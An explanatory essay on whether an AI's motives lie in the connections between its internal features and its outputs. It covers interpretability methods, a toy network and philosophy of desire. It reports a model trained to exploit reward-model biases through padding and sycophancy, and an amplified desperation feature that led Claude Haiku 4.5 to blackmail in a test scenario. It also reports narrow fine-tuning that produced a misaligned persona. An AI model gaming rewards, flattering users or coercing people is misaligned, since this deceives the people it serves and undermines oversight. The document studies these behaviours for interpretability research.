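# Is machine motivation located in the connections from representations to actions?

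## Features, connections and the question of where a motive lies

A language model can represent something without doing anything to bring it about. Reward models are a convenient example. These programs score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to give the kind of answer people prefer, and their scores have known faults. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) reports that past work has shown reward models can reward length, formatting, made-up content and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The paper's own search showed that a leading reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, often gives higher scores to answers with redundant spacing.

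Two chatbots can both have the concept of what reward models like, even though only one acts on it. The first lists those preferences accurately when a user asks, but still writes answers of ordinary length and spacing. The second pads and flatters wherever it can because reward models score such answers highly. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot of the second kind, the RM-sycophant model, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined its internals in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

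One proposal is that the two chatbots differ in their internal connections. The feature that represents what reward models score highly could be the same in both, and the motive would lie in what that feature affects. If motives do lie in connections, a list of a model's concepts will not reveal which of them the model acts on. A safety team that searched for the concept of deception, for example, would expect to find it in any capable model, including an honest one, since a model needs the concept to summarise a spy novel.

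### How a transformer gets from text to a word

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. Weights are the numbers that training sets and that stay the same from one prompt to the next. In a kitchen scale, the activations correspond to the reading, which depends on what is in the pan, and the weights correspond to the stiffness of the spring, which determines how far the needle moves for each gram.

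A feature is a direction in a network's activations that tends to be active when a particular concept is relevant. A direction is a combination of activity across neurons, the network's individual units, in fixed proportions. A screen makes orange in a similar way, by mixing red and green light in a certain proportion, and makes a brighter orange with more of the same mixture. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example with three neurons: 1 and 2 active together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Using combinations can let a network represent many more concepts than it has neurons.

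A connection is the influence that one feature has on another feature or on the output. It is like the wire between a doorbell button and its chime. An electrician who moves the wire to a lamp changes what the button does without changing the button. Whatever activates a feature is upstream of it, and whatever the feature affects is downstream.

In a transformer, attention layers move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information within each position. Both add their results to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers read. Each MLP neuron adds one fixed vector multiplied by the neuron's activation, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. After the last layer, the network converts the running total at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary,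 and a high-scoring token becomes the next piece of text. The process then repeats with that token added.

Lindsey and colleagues traced these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then activated features that promote the word "Austin". The Dallas features also activated the "Austin" features directly.

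The arithmetic of a single connection comes from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and that its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a strength of 0.5. It contributes 2. The target feature sums everything that arrives and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Doubling the activation doubles the contribution, and so does doubling the strength of the connection. If the strength is zero, the source can be as active as it likes and contribute nothing by that route. Much of the disagreement about where a motive lies is a disagreement about which factor in this product training changes.

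In their formula, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention pattern fixed at whatever it was on the prompt, so they can account for information that moved from one word to another but not for why the model moved it. The method therefore misses any influence a feature might have by redirecting attention.

### Tools for finding features and testing them

Researchers have to find the features at both ends of a connection before they can measure it. Single neurons looked like poor candidates because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns a large list of features and rewrites the activations at one place in the model as a sum of a few of them. Its training balances reproducing the original activations accurately against keeping few features active at once. Researchers then label each feature by reading the passages of text that activate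 it most strongly. The labelled features describe the model's state at one point, but not how that state produces the next.

A transcoder learns to imitate one step of the computation, producing an MLP layer's output from its input, again through a small number of active features. Each feature reads one pattern and writes another, so a researcher can calculate the strength of the connection between two features by comparing what the earlier one writes with what the later one reads. The imitation is rough. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of a small 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku and report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A connection found with a transcoder is therefore a hypothesis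 to test on the model itself.

In one such test, called steering, the researcher adds a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs and watches how the output changes. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a feature for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Amplifying it moved the model's responses from balanced ones to strong assertions of American superiority.

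In ablation, researchers remove a feature's direction, or more harshly push it below zero, and see what disappears. Anthropic found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B for rhetoric in line with the Chinese Communist Party. With that feature suppressed, the model discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do. Researchers can also combine removal and addition. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

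Turning a feature up and turning it down can lead to different conclusions about whether it drives a behaviour. Suppressing the American exceptionalism feature had no notable effect, which suggests that a feature can be capable of driving a behaviour without doing so in ordinary use. Neither test separates the two factors in the product above, because changing a feature affects the output only if connections lead from it to the output, and a strong connection has an effect only when something activates the feature.

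Researchers still disagree about how good a unit the learned feature is. Different teams that mapped the same model reported different results, as Astral Codex Ten recounts, and a feature labeled "God" might turn out to respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, argues that researchers can skip the learned features because a network's own neurons are mostly legible. Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In the same article, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that a neuron with a clear meaning could still play a quite different part in combination with others. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*,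 found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

The question about motives applies to neurons as well as features, since a neuron also has things that activate it and things that it affects. The evidence is less secure, because a claim that training left a feature unchanged is only as reliable as the method used to identify the feature.

### What fine-tuning does

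A model acquires most of its concepts in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on much less data, that gives the model a particular behaviour. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes the recipe OpenAI published in early 2022 with its InstructGPT model. OpenAI first trained the model to produce text like chat sessions that people had written, which is called supervised fine-tuning, or training by demonstrations. OpenAI then hired 40 contractors to rank responses by how well they followed its guidelines for an assistant, and used reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) to make responses like the higher-ranked ones more likely.

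These rankings are preferences, which record that one answer is better than another but not what the ideal answer would be. Some methods adjust the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Others first train a reward model to predict the rankings. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Training by reward does not require a model of human taste. For a programming task, the reward can be whether the code passes its tests.

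If a reward model wrongly favours long answers, training a chatbot on its scores will tend to make the chatbot's answers longer, whether or not the chatbot has any representation of reward models. Long answers alone are therefore weak evidence of a motive to please reward models, because they could come from a habit of writing at length.

All these methods change the weights, but they specify only which outputs should become more likely. The training procedure determines where in the network the change happens. Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had after pretraining, so new behaviour may well come from using existing concepts in new ways. To check this in a given case, researchers use model diffing, which compares the model's internals before and after training. One tool for this is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns from both models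 at once.

### Belief, desire and motive

The philosophical distinction between beliefs and desires fits the two chatbots fairly well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) compares beliefs to declarative sentences and desires to imperatives. If Nora believes that there is tea in the cupboard and there is none, her belief is wrong and should change. If she wants tea in the cupboard and there is none, nothing is wrong with the want, and she goes to the shop to buy some. A belief should fit the world, while a desire moves its holder to make the world fit it. Philosophers disagree about what this contrast amounts to when taken literally, but the ordinary version is enough to distinguish the chatbots. Both have something like an accurate belief about reward models, but only one also has something that functions like a desire.

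According to the most widely held theory, a desire is a disposition to act. In its simple form, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This definition is too broad, because a person who stutters is disposed to stutter but does not want to. The common fix is to add belief, so that someone who desires a thing is disposed to take whatever actions they believe are likely to bring it about. Rival theories explain desire in other terms, such as pleasure, how good a thing appears, or what drives learning by reward.

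A machine's motive, as the term is used here, is whatever makes the machine tend to bring something about rather than merely represent it. This definition is functional, so it doesn't imply that a language model feels an urge or enjoys success. Philosophy has a precedent for leaving feeling out of the definition. *Desire* (Pettit, 1998) discusses an account that identifies desire by the role it plays, together with belief, in producing action.

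### Three answers

Downstream connections are the first place to look for a motive. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results that its contributors ask readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting, gives a small example. Two features in a model both responded to text about the colour green, and both were active when a user asked for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect because its connections led to features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use. The researchers saw a similar split among features related to desperation. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and only that one led Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail in a test scenario when amplified. If motives lie in these connections, training gives a model a motive by building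 or strengthening the path from a concept to behaviour.

Alternatively, the motive is an active feature. The connections from concept to behaviour may already exist after pretraining, since a model that can write a villain's lines must have some path from villainy to words. Further training would then change how often the feature is active. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) offers some support for this view. Training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in many others, and OpenAI attributes this spread to a single feature that represents a misaligned persona and controls the behaviour.

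A motive may also be something more flexible than a connection or an active feature. A fixed connection from "what reward models like" to "write at length" would produce long answers automatically, like a stutter or a tic, while a desire selects different means when beliefs about the means change. One could test this by telling the chatbot that writes to please reward models that they have begun to penalise long answers. If it has a motive in this fuller sense, its answers should get shorter without further training, whereas a fixed connection would leave them as long as before.

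## Three changes that could turn a concept into a motive: a worked example

Training could strengthen the connections of a model's concept of reward models, activate that concept more often, or build a route to padded answers that bypasses it. A network small enough to work out by hand shows how these three changes differ and which measurements would reveal them.

### The toy network

The network has two inputs. The cue a is 1 if the prompt mentions reward models and 0 if it does not, and s is 1 on any turn where the assistant writes. The unit c represents what reward models like, and the output y is the tendency to pad the answer:

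c = ReLU(u × a + v × s)

y = w × c + h × s

ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The other letters are weights: u and v are upstream of the concept, w connects the concept to the output, and h connects the assistant's turn directly to the output. At the start, u = 1 and the other three are 0, so the concept becomes active when the prompt mentions reward models but has no effect on the output. This represents the chatbot that can list what reward models score highly but does not act on that knowledge.

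In the downstream case, training raises w from 0 to 2. In the upstream case, w is already 2, perhaps because pretraining connected the concept to padded text. Training then raises v from 0 to 1, which makes the concept active on every assistant turn. In the bypass case, training raises h from 0 to 2 and does not change any connection to or from c.

The table gives the results for a prompt that mentions reward models, (1,1), and one that does not, (0,1). The sensitivity dy/dc is how much y changes per unit change in c when everything else is held fixed. In this network it equals w.

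| Network | Prompt (a,s) | c | y | dy/dc | c × dy/dc | y with c set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start | (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After downstream training (also the base for upstream training) | (1,1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After downstream training (also the base for upstream training) | (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| After upstream training | (1,1) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
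| After upstream training | (0,1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After bypass training | (1,1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| After bypass training | (0,1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Of the three changes, only upstream training changes c, and only downstream training changes dy/dc. A researcher who found that activations had not changed would therefore have ruled out only upstream training, and might wrongly attribute the behaviour to the concept's connections when it does not use the concept. Setting c to zero would reveal the bypass, because the padding would remain, but it would not distinguish upstream from downstream training.

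The choice of prompts matters too. On the prompt that mentions reward models, the downstream and bypass networks produce the same output, and the product c × dy/dc rises by 2 in both the downstream and upstream cases. The prompt that doesn't mention reward models distinguishes the downstream case from the upstream one, because the product rises there only if training has made the concept active without a cue.

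One network appears in the table twice, as the result of downstream training and as the starting point of upstream training. The labels describe what a particular training run changed, but a finished network's behaviour can result from several runs. After both runs, the network pads on every turn because c is active and w is large. Anyone who compared it only with the w = 2 network would attribute the padding to c's activity alone.

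A single training run can also change both sides. If it takes the starting network to v = 1 and w = 2, y on the prompt without the cue goes from 0 to 2, but either change alone would have left it at 0. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) measures this kind of dependence in real models by combining the early layers of a base model or its trained descendant with the late layers of either one. The measure is how far the trained late layers shift the scores towards the token that the trained model prefers. In OpenMath2, a mathematics model built on Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 3.43 when those layers received the base model's early state and 3.28 when they received their own, so the late change worked by itself. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the average shift was 0.76 with the base model's early state and 2.44 with the trained model's own, so most of the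 late change's effect depended on the early change.

In another experiment, Zhou fine-tuned models to give identical answers, but requested the answer format in ordinary words for one version and in invented codes for the other. The codes made the late layers depend more on the early ones in all six comparisons. How a behaviour is requested during training can therefore affect which parts of the network change, even when the behaviour is the same. However, the crossing test does not distinguish a downstream change from a bypass. In the toy network, both would appear as late changes that work equally well on either early state.

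### Attribution as an approximation

Setting c to zero and running the network again shows what y would be without c. This takes little compute for one unit, but *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) typically uses a list of two million features, and a separate run for each would take too much. Attribution estimates all these effects at once from the activations and the sensitivities.

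Let y(c) be the output as a function of c, with the rest of the network's inputs held at their values for the prompt. The effect of c, compared with some baseline value c₀, is y(c) − y(c₀). A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance, so

y(c₀) ≈ y(c) + (c₀ − c) × dy/dc,

and rearranging gives

y(c) − y(c₀) ≈ (c − c₀) × dy/dc.

The right-hand side is the attribution. Estimating a function from its slope in this way is called a first-order Taylor approximation. With a baseline of zero, the attribution is c × dy/dc. In the toy network, y is a straight-line function of c, so in every row of the table the attribution exactly equals the fall in y when c is set to zero.

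The activation factor, c − c₀, depends on the network upstream of the concept, and the sensitivity depends on the network downstream. Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe the sensitivity as identifying features that could cause an output, and the whole product as identifying features that did. After downstream training, the concept could cause padding on either prompt, but it does so only on the one that mentions reward models. Real networks contain many connections that could matter but never do, since a connection can be strong even if the features it joins are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no clear relation to games.

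The choice of baseline can hide the effect of upstream training. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use a feature's average activation over a large set of prompts as the baseline, instead of zero. In the toy network, the equivalent would be the average over its two prompts. Before upstream training, c is 1 and 0, the average is 0.5, and the attributions are +1 and −1. After upstream training, c is 2 and 1, the average is 1.5, and the attributions are still +1 and −1, because training raised the average by as much as it raised c on each prompt. Using the base model's average for both networks would show the change, with attributions of +3 and +1 after training.

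Attribution can be wrong when the output is a nonlinear function of the variable. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives an example that can be written y = 1 − ReLU(1 − c). The output rises with c until c reaches 1, then saturates and stays flat. At c = 2 the sensitivity is zero and so is the attribution, yet setting c to zero would take the output from 1 to 0. This can mislead a comparison of models before and after training. If training moved c from 0.5 to 2 in this network, the sensitivity would fall from 1 to 0, and a change upstream of c would look like a cut connection downstream of it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) addresses the problem with integrated gradients, a method that averages the sensitivity along the straight path from the baseline to the actual value. The average here is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct effect of 1.

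Large interventions make attribution less accurate for a related reason. For a single feature, the leading error is half the curvature of y times the square of the change in c, so doubling the change quadruples that error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared estimates with true effects for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most influential components, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution ranked it 27th. Most of the curvature came from the rest of the network, so the error would be hard to predict by inspecting the component alone. Including the curvature in the estimate usually helped, but in Pythia-410M the change was so large that the correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. Attribution is a reasonable way to shortlist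 features to check by ablation.

### Did the feature grow or did the connection?

Doubling a number before applying ReLU gives the same result as doubling it afterward. This creates a problem for any claim about the size of a feature or a connection. Suppose a network has u = 1 and w = 1, with v and h at zero, so that y is 1 when the prompt mentions reward models. One training run doubles w ("the connection grew"), and another doubles u ("the feature grew"). Both raise y to 2, and the two trained networks give the same output for every input.

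Real models have the same freedom. According to *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), this rescaling is exact for ReLU networks and for part of SwiGLU, an MLP design found in Llama-style models, but not for the older GELU design. Kim (2026) shows in *Same Function, Different Gradients* how misleading this freedom can be. Kim wrote a single trained text classifier in two ways that made identical predictions, then removed the attention heads that seemed least important, judging by the size of their gradients (the sensitivities to their weights). One version kept an accuracy of 95% and the other fell to 51%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a sparse autoencoder can also halve a learned feature's activation and double the vector that goes with it, so steering by "one unit" may not be the same intervention in two different autoencoders.

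Attribution with a baseline of zero avoids the problem, because doubling c halves dy/dc and the product stays the same. Some of the distinction between upstream and downstream also does not depend on scale, because rescaling cannot make a zero nonzero. In the downstream case the connection did not exist before training, and in the upstream case the concept was inactive on the prompt without the cue. Rescaling also leaves the ratio between a feature's activations on two prompts unchanged. Researchers therefore have stronger grounds for reporting that a feature has become active in new situations than for reporting that it has become larger.

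Scale does affect what further training will change. In the network with u = 1 and w = 2, on the prompt that mentions reward models, a small increase in v raises y twice as fast as the same increase in w. Ordinary gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect, so it would move v twice as fast. Doubling u and halving w leaves the function unchanged, but w then moves twice as fast as v. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves a general version of this result. Whether training mostly changes upstream or downstream weights can therefore depend partly on how the base model happened to divide its scale between them.

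The starting network is a more extreme case. With w at 0, changing u or v has no effect on y, so training has to change w or h first. If the prompts never mention reward models, c is zero as well, and training can change only h. It would then produce padding through the bypass, however well the network represented reward models beforehand.

### Which layer the question is about

Suppose that y is a unit in the middle of a longer network and represents the idea of writing at length, which later layers turn into text. Downstream training strengthens the connection from c to y. A researcher who studies y would find that its activity has changed but the connections from it to the text have not. The same weight change is downstream of the concept of reward models and upstream of the idea of writing at length. So the claim that training changed connections and left features alone is incomplete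 unless we specify which features.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a real case of this. Laubrock asked language models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the answer from the models' activations. The probes did well, but the models' own answers were poor, and further training after pretraining made them worse on average. Laubrock concludes that the training mainly changed how the models read out what they represented, which is a change downstream of the representation of the text. But in the two models with intermediate versions available, the weights responsible were in the early layers. From the middle of the network onwards, copying activations at the words after the text, such as those of the question, transferred the change from one version of a model to another, while copying activations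 at the text itself did not. The training had changed the connections leading out of the text's representation, and this changed the activations at the question a few layers later.

The proposal about motives can meet this difficulty because it concerns a particular concept, so we can ask what changed upstream and downstream of that concept. It would be harder to defend as a claim about features in general, since changing almost any connection will alter the activation of some later feature.

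### When the prompt changes the connection

In the toy network w is the same for every prompt. A transformer's attention layers are less rigid. Each attention layer contains several heads, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that a head does two separable jobs: it determines which earlier tokens to take information from, and it determines what that information contributes at its destination. The weights fix the second job, but the first depends on the text. For a feature s at one word and a feature t at a later one, a simplified version of the formula in Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, is

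contribution = activation of s × fixed strength × attention weight.

The attention weight lies between 0 and 1. The head computes it by comparing features at the later word with features at the earlier one, so other features in the prompt can strengthen or weaken the connection between s and t.

Kamath and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French for "the opposite of 'small' is" with the French word for "big". A few attention heads carried information from features for "small" to features for "large". These heads attended to the word "small" partly because features for the idea of an opposite were active at a later position in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features, the model began to answer with "small" and its synonyms. The word "small" was still in the prompt, but its features now affected the output differently.

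The toy network can include this if its output becomes y = w × g × c + h × s, where g is an attention weight. Let w be 2, and let g be 1 when the prompt contains an instruction to write what reward models like and 0 otherwise. Adding the instruction then raises dy/dc from 0 to 2, as downstream training did, but without changing any learned weight.

Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved a much more general result in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. For most modern transformer designs, one can delete the prompt and reproduce its effect exactly by altering the weights. They tested this on Google's Gemma 3 with a request for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. Without the request, the altered model gave nearly the same scores for each next token as the original model did with it. This only partly resembles training,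 because they had to calculate a new alteration for every token, whereas training produces one set of weights for all of them.

A sensitivity measured on a single prompt therefore depends on both the weights and the prompt. A chatbot that pads because of its instructions and one that pads because of its training could have the same dy/dc on that prompt, and a researcher would need to remove the instructions to tell them apart. Attention also lets training strengthen a connection indirectly. If training made the features that open g active on every assistant turn, the concept of reward models would gain an effect on the output even though c and w were unchanged. That change occurs upstream of g, but it affects what happens downstream of the concept.

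Attribution can easily miss such a connection while it is closed. *AtP* (2024) identifies attention as a source of false negatives. These occur because a head turns its matching scores into attention weights with a function called softmax, which is almost flat when the weight is near 0 or 1. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight g becomes large only once the score has risen by about log(1/g). For a weight of 0.01, a rise of 4.6 would bring the weight to about 0.5, but an estimate from the slope at the starting point would predict a weight of less than 0.06.

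## The view that motivation lies in the downstream connections

In the toy network, downstream training turned an idle concept into a cause of padding by strengthening its connection to the output. The connection view is that motives in general work this way. The argument for it has three premises:

1. The same representation can occur in a system that pursues the thing represented and in a system that only describes it.
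2. Where it does, the two systems differ in what the representation causes.
3. Whatever makes that difference is where the motive lies.

A representation's effects depend on its connections, so if all three premises are true, the motive lies in those connections. The first two premises hold up reasonably well if worded carefully, but the third is too strong.

### Can pursuing and describing share a representation?

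Most philosophers of mind would accept the first premise. *A Pure Representationalist Account of Belief and Desire* (Pearce 2016) describes the standard view, on which a belief and a desire can have exactly the same content and differ only in the role that content plays. The best reason to accept this view is that beliefs and desires have to combine. If Nora wants a job and believes that bribing the recruiter would get it for her, the two states fit together because both are about her getting the job. If her desire used a representation unrelated to the one in her belief, she would need a way to translate between them before the belief could guide her.

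Pearce rejects the standard view because it explains too little. Suppose we say that someone took an umbrella because they were in a state that tends to make people take umbrellas. Pearce compares this explanation to that of the Molière character who says that opium sends people to sleep because of its "dormative virtue". It rules out some possibilities, such as the person having mistaken the umbrella for a sword, but it doesn't show why taking the umbrella made sense to them. Pearce proposes instead that desires have extra content, because they represent things as rewarding. The two chatbots would then have different representations, since one would represent long answers and the other would represent them as rewarding.

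The chatbot that only describes is an awkward case for this proposal, because it can state correctly that long answers earn reward, and so in one sense represents them as rewarding, yet it still writes answers of ordinary length. Pearce could reply that the relevant representations are the ones neuroscientists posit in goal-directed learning, not statements about reward. But it is hard to say what distinguishes the two except their effects on learning and choice, which is again a difference in role. A connection in a neural network is also less mysterious than a dormitive virtue, since a researcher can measure it separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

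A different objection comes from theories of what gives a representation its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a family of theories in which content depends at least partly on functions, such as the functions of the systems that use the representation. If training connects a concept to whatever controls the length of answers, a new system uses the concept, and its content may have changed even though the same texts activate it. A defender of the premise can answer by identifying a feature by its direction and the inputs that activate it, ignoring its uses. This makes the premise testable, but the content then stays fixed partly by definition. That problem is small if the old uses survive, as they do in a chatbot that pads its answers and can still list what reward models score highly.

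The first premise is only that a shared representation is possible. Anthropic found two desperation features, only one of which led to blackmail when amplified. This suggests that a model may sometimes have one feature for discussing something and another for acting on it. If models usually worked this way, the premise would still be true but would rarely apply.

### Does the representation have different effects?

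Pearce's job example also supports the second premise. If Nora wants the job and believes that a bribe would secure it, she has a motive to offer the bribe. If she instead believes that she will get the job anyway and that a bribe would secure it, she has no such motive. The contents are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how they function in her mind.

However, upstream training also changes what a concept causes, and bypass training produces the behaviour without the concept. The second premise therefore supports the connection view only when the concept is equally active in both systems and the behaviour depends on it. Whether a trained model meets those conditions is an empirical question.

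The relevant effects might also be on learning rather than behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, under learning-based theories, an organism could desire sunny days without being moved to do anything about them or even feeling pleased when the sun comes out. Its representation of sunny days would only have to drive a certain kind of learning. This sounds odd, but the second premise still holds, because driving learning is something a representation does.

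### Dretske on how learning makes an indicator a cause

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske gave a detailed account of how learning could connect a representation to behaviour. He treats behaviour as a process in which an internal state, C, causes a movement, M. A triggering cause sets off the process on a particular occasion, while a structuring cause explains why C leads to M rather than to something else. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) illustrates the distinction with a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor to move, but the hardware and programming are the reason it has that effect.

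Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, describe Dretske's account of how a rat learns to press a lever when a light comes on. Before training, some state of the rat's brain already indicates the light, meaning that it reliably occurs when the light is on, but this state has no effect on the rat's paw. Pressing the lever produces food only while the light is on. Eventually the rat happens to press it at that time and gets food, which strengthens the connection from the indicator to the movement. After enough rewards, the indicator controls the movement. A state that indicated the cage floor would not gain the same control, because the floor is there whether or not pressing produces food.

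The trained rat presses the lever at a particular moment because the light has come on, which is the triggering cause. The light makes it press rather than scratch because C indicated the light during training, which is the structuring cause. Dretske holds that C now has the function of indicating the light, and so has become a simple kind of belief. The rat's learning corresponds to downstream training in the toy network.

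There is good biological evidence that learning can work like this. The sea slug *Aplysia* withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. As Lockery and Stich recount, experimenters paired the activity of one touch-sensing neuron with a shock to the slug's tail. The slug's response to that neuron grew, but its response to an unpaired touch-sensing neuron did not. They traced the change to the synapse between the sensing neuron and the motor neuron. This synapse already existed, and learning strengthened it. This is a direct example of a downstream change, although withdrawing a gill is very different from trying to please a reward model.

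More complicated behaviour is harder to fit into the account. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, objects that most beliefs do not lead to any particular movement. If you believe that someone has insulted you, you might do nothing, hit them, or start planning their downfall, depending on what else you believe and want. A belief that got its content by becoming a cause of one of these movements could not explain the others. In *How Reasons Explain Behaviour* (1996), Dretske replied to a similar complaint that the account could cover novel behaviour, and that a whole chapter of the 1988 book was about this. The account extends naturally if learning gives C a role in combination with other states instead of tying it to one movement. Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could do this. Training can do it in language models, since the Texas features in the Dallas example promoted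 "Austin" in combination with features for naming a capital. But language models learn differently from the rat, so this supports the connection view more than it supports Dretske's account.

### Does the meaning explain the connection?

Dretske wanted to show that a state's meaning helps explain what an animal does. Ludwig objects that, on Dretske's definition, C acquires its meaning only when learning has made it a cause of M, so the meaning cannot explain how C became a cause of M. The earlier fact that C indicated the light explains that instead.

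Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, develop this into a three-step argument. They first argue that Dretske would have to distinguish meanings much more finely than is plausible. Lockery and Stich had illustrated this kind of difficulty with a bird that eats foul-tasting monarch butterflies, learns to avoid them, and then also avoids viceroys, which look the same but are harmless. If the bird's internal state means whatever explains the learning, it should mean "foul-tasting monarch", because only those butterflies punished the bird. But the bird cannot tell a foul-tasting monarch from a viceroy, or from a monarch that tastes fine.

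In the second step, Hofmann and Schulte argue that facts about the information a state carries are better candidates for structuring causes than facts about its meaning. In the third, they replace information with co-instantiation, the mere fact that the internal state and the external condition occurred together. If the rat's internal state had coincided with the light on every training trial by luck, it would not have been a reliable sign of the light, but the food would still have strengthened the same connection.

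The best reply begins with one that Dretske made to an early version of Ludwig's paper in 1991, that a state's meaning is a pointer to the facts that had the causal effect. Saying that the rat presses because C means that the light is on is then a short way to refer to what happened in training. The reply can add that, in ordinary cases, C and the light kept occurring together because C is a reliable sign of the light, so information explains the coincidences, and the coincidences explain the connection. This is a reasonable defence of information, but it gives meaning no causal role of its own, which is less than Dretske hoped to show.

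The connection view can be true even if Dretske is wrong here, because he and these critics disagree about which facts explain the connection from C to M, and the connection exists on any of their answers. Defenders of the view also have a reason to drop Dretske's emphasis on history. Ludwig points out that if we were convinced that a person had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain what they did by their reasons. Similarly, if someone set a chatbot's weights by hand to the values that training would have produced, it would pad its answers in the same way as the trained chatbot. On a functional definition of motive, the two chatbots have the same motive, even though only one of them was trained.

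The butterfly example raises a more practical problem. A chatbot trained on a reward model's scores might learn to pad its answers because of a concept of what reward models score highly, or because of a broader concept of what any grader scores highly. If the training examples never separate the two, we cannot tell from the reward history which concept training connected to padding, and would have to look inside the chatbot to find out.

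### Dretske's desires are not the connections

For Dretske, the state that gained control of the rat's paw is a belief about the light. Ludwig describes the desire, by contrast, as the tendency for a connection to form between an indicator and a movement when the movement brings about a certain result. The rat's desire for food is whatever makes food strengthen such connections. Without this desire, the same pellets would not teach the rat to press the lever.

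Dretske's account therefore supports a connection view of behaviour more directly than a connection view of desire. The connection from C to M explains why the rat presses, but the desire determined which connections could form. For a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning, the nearest equivalent of this desire is the reward model and the training procedure, neither of which is part of the finished chatbot. Applied strictly, the theory might imply that the chatbot has no desire of its own, even though a desire built its connections.

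Timothy Schroeder turned Dretske's idea into a full theory of desire in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it further with Nomy Arpaly. Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* that their theory identifies a desire with a state of the brain's reward system that makes something count as a reward when it arrives. One attraction of the theory is that it can account for Radioman, a character invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn, who turns on every radio he finds without enjoying it or seeing any point in it. Radioman is disposed to act but does not seem to want anything.

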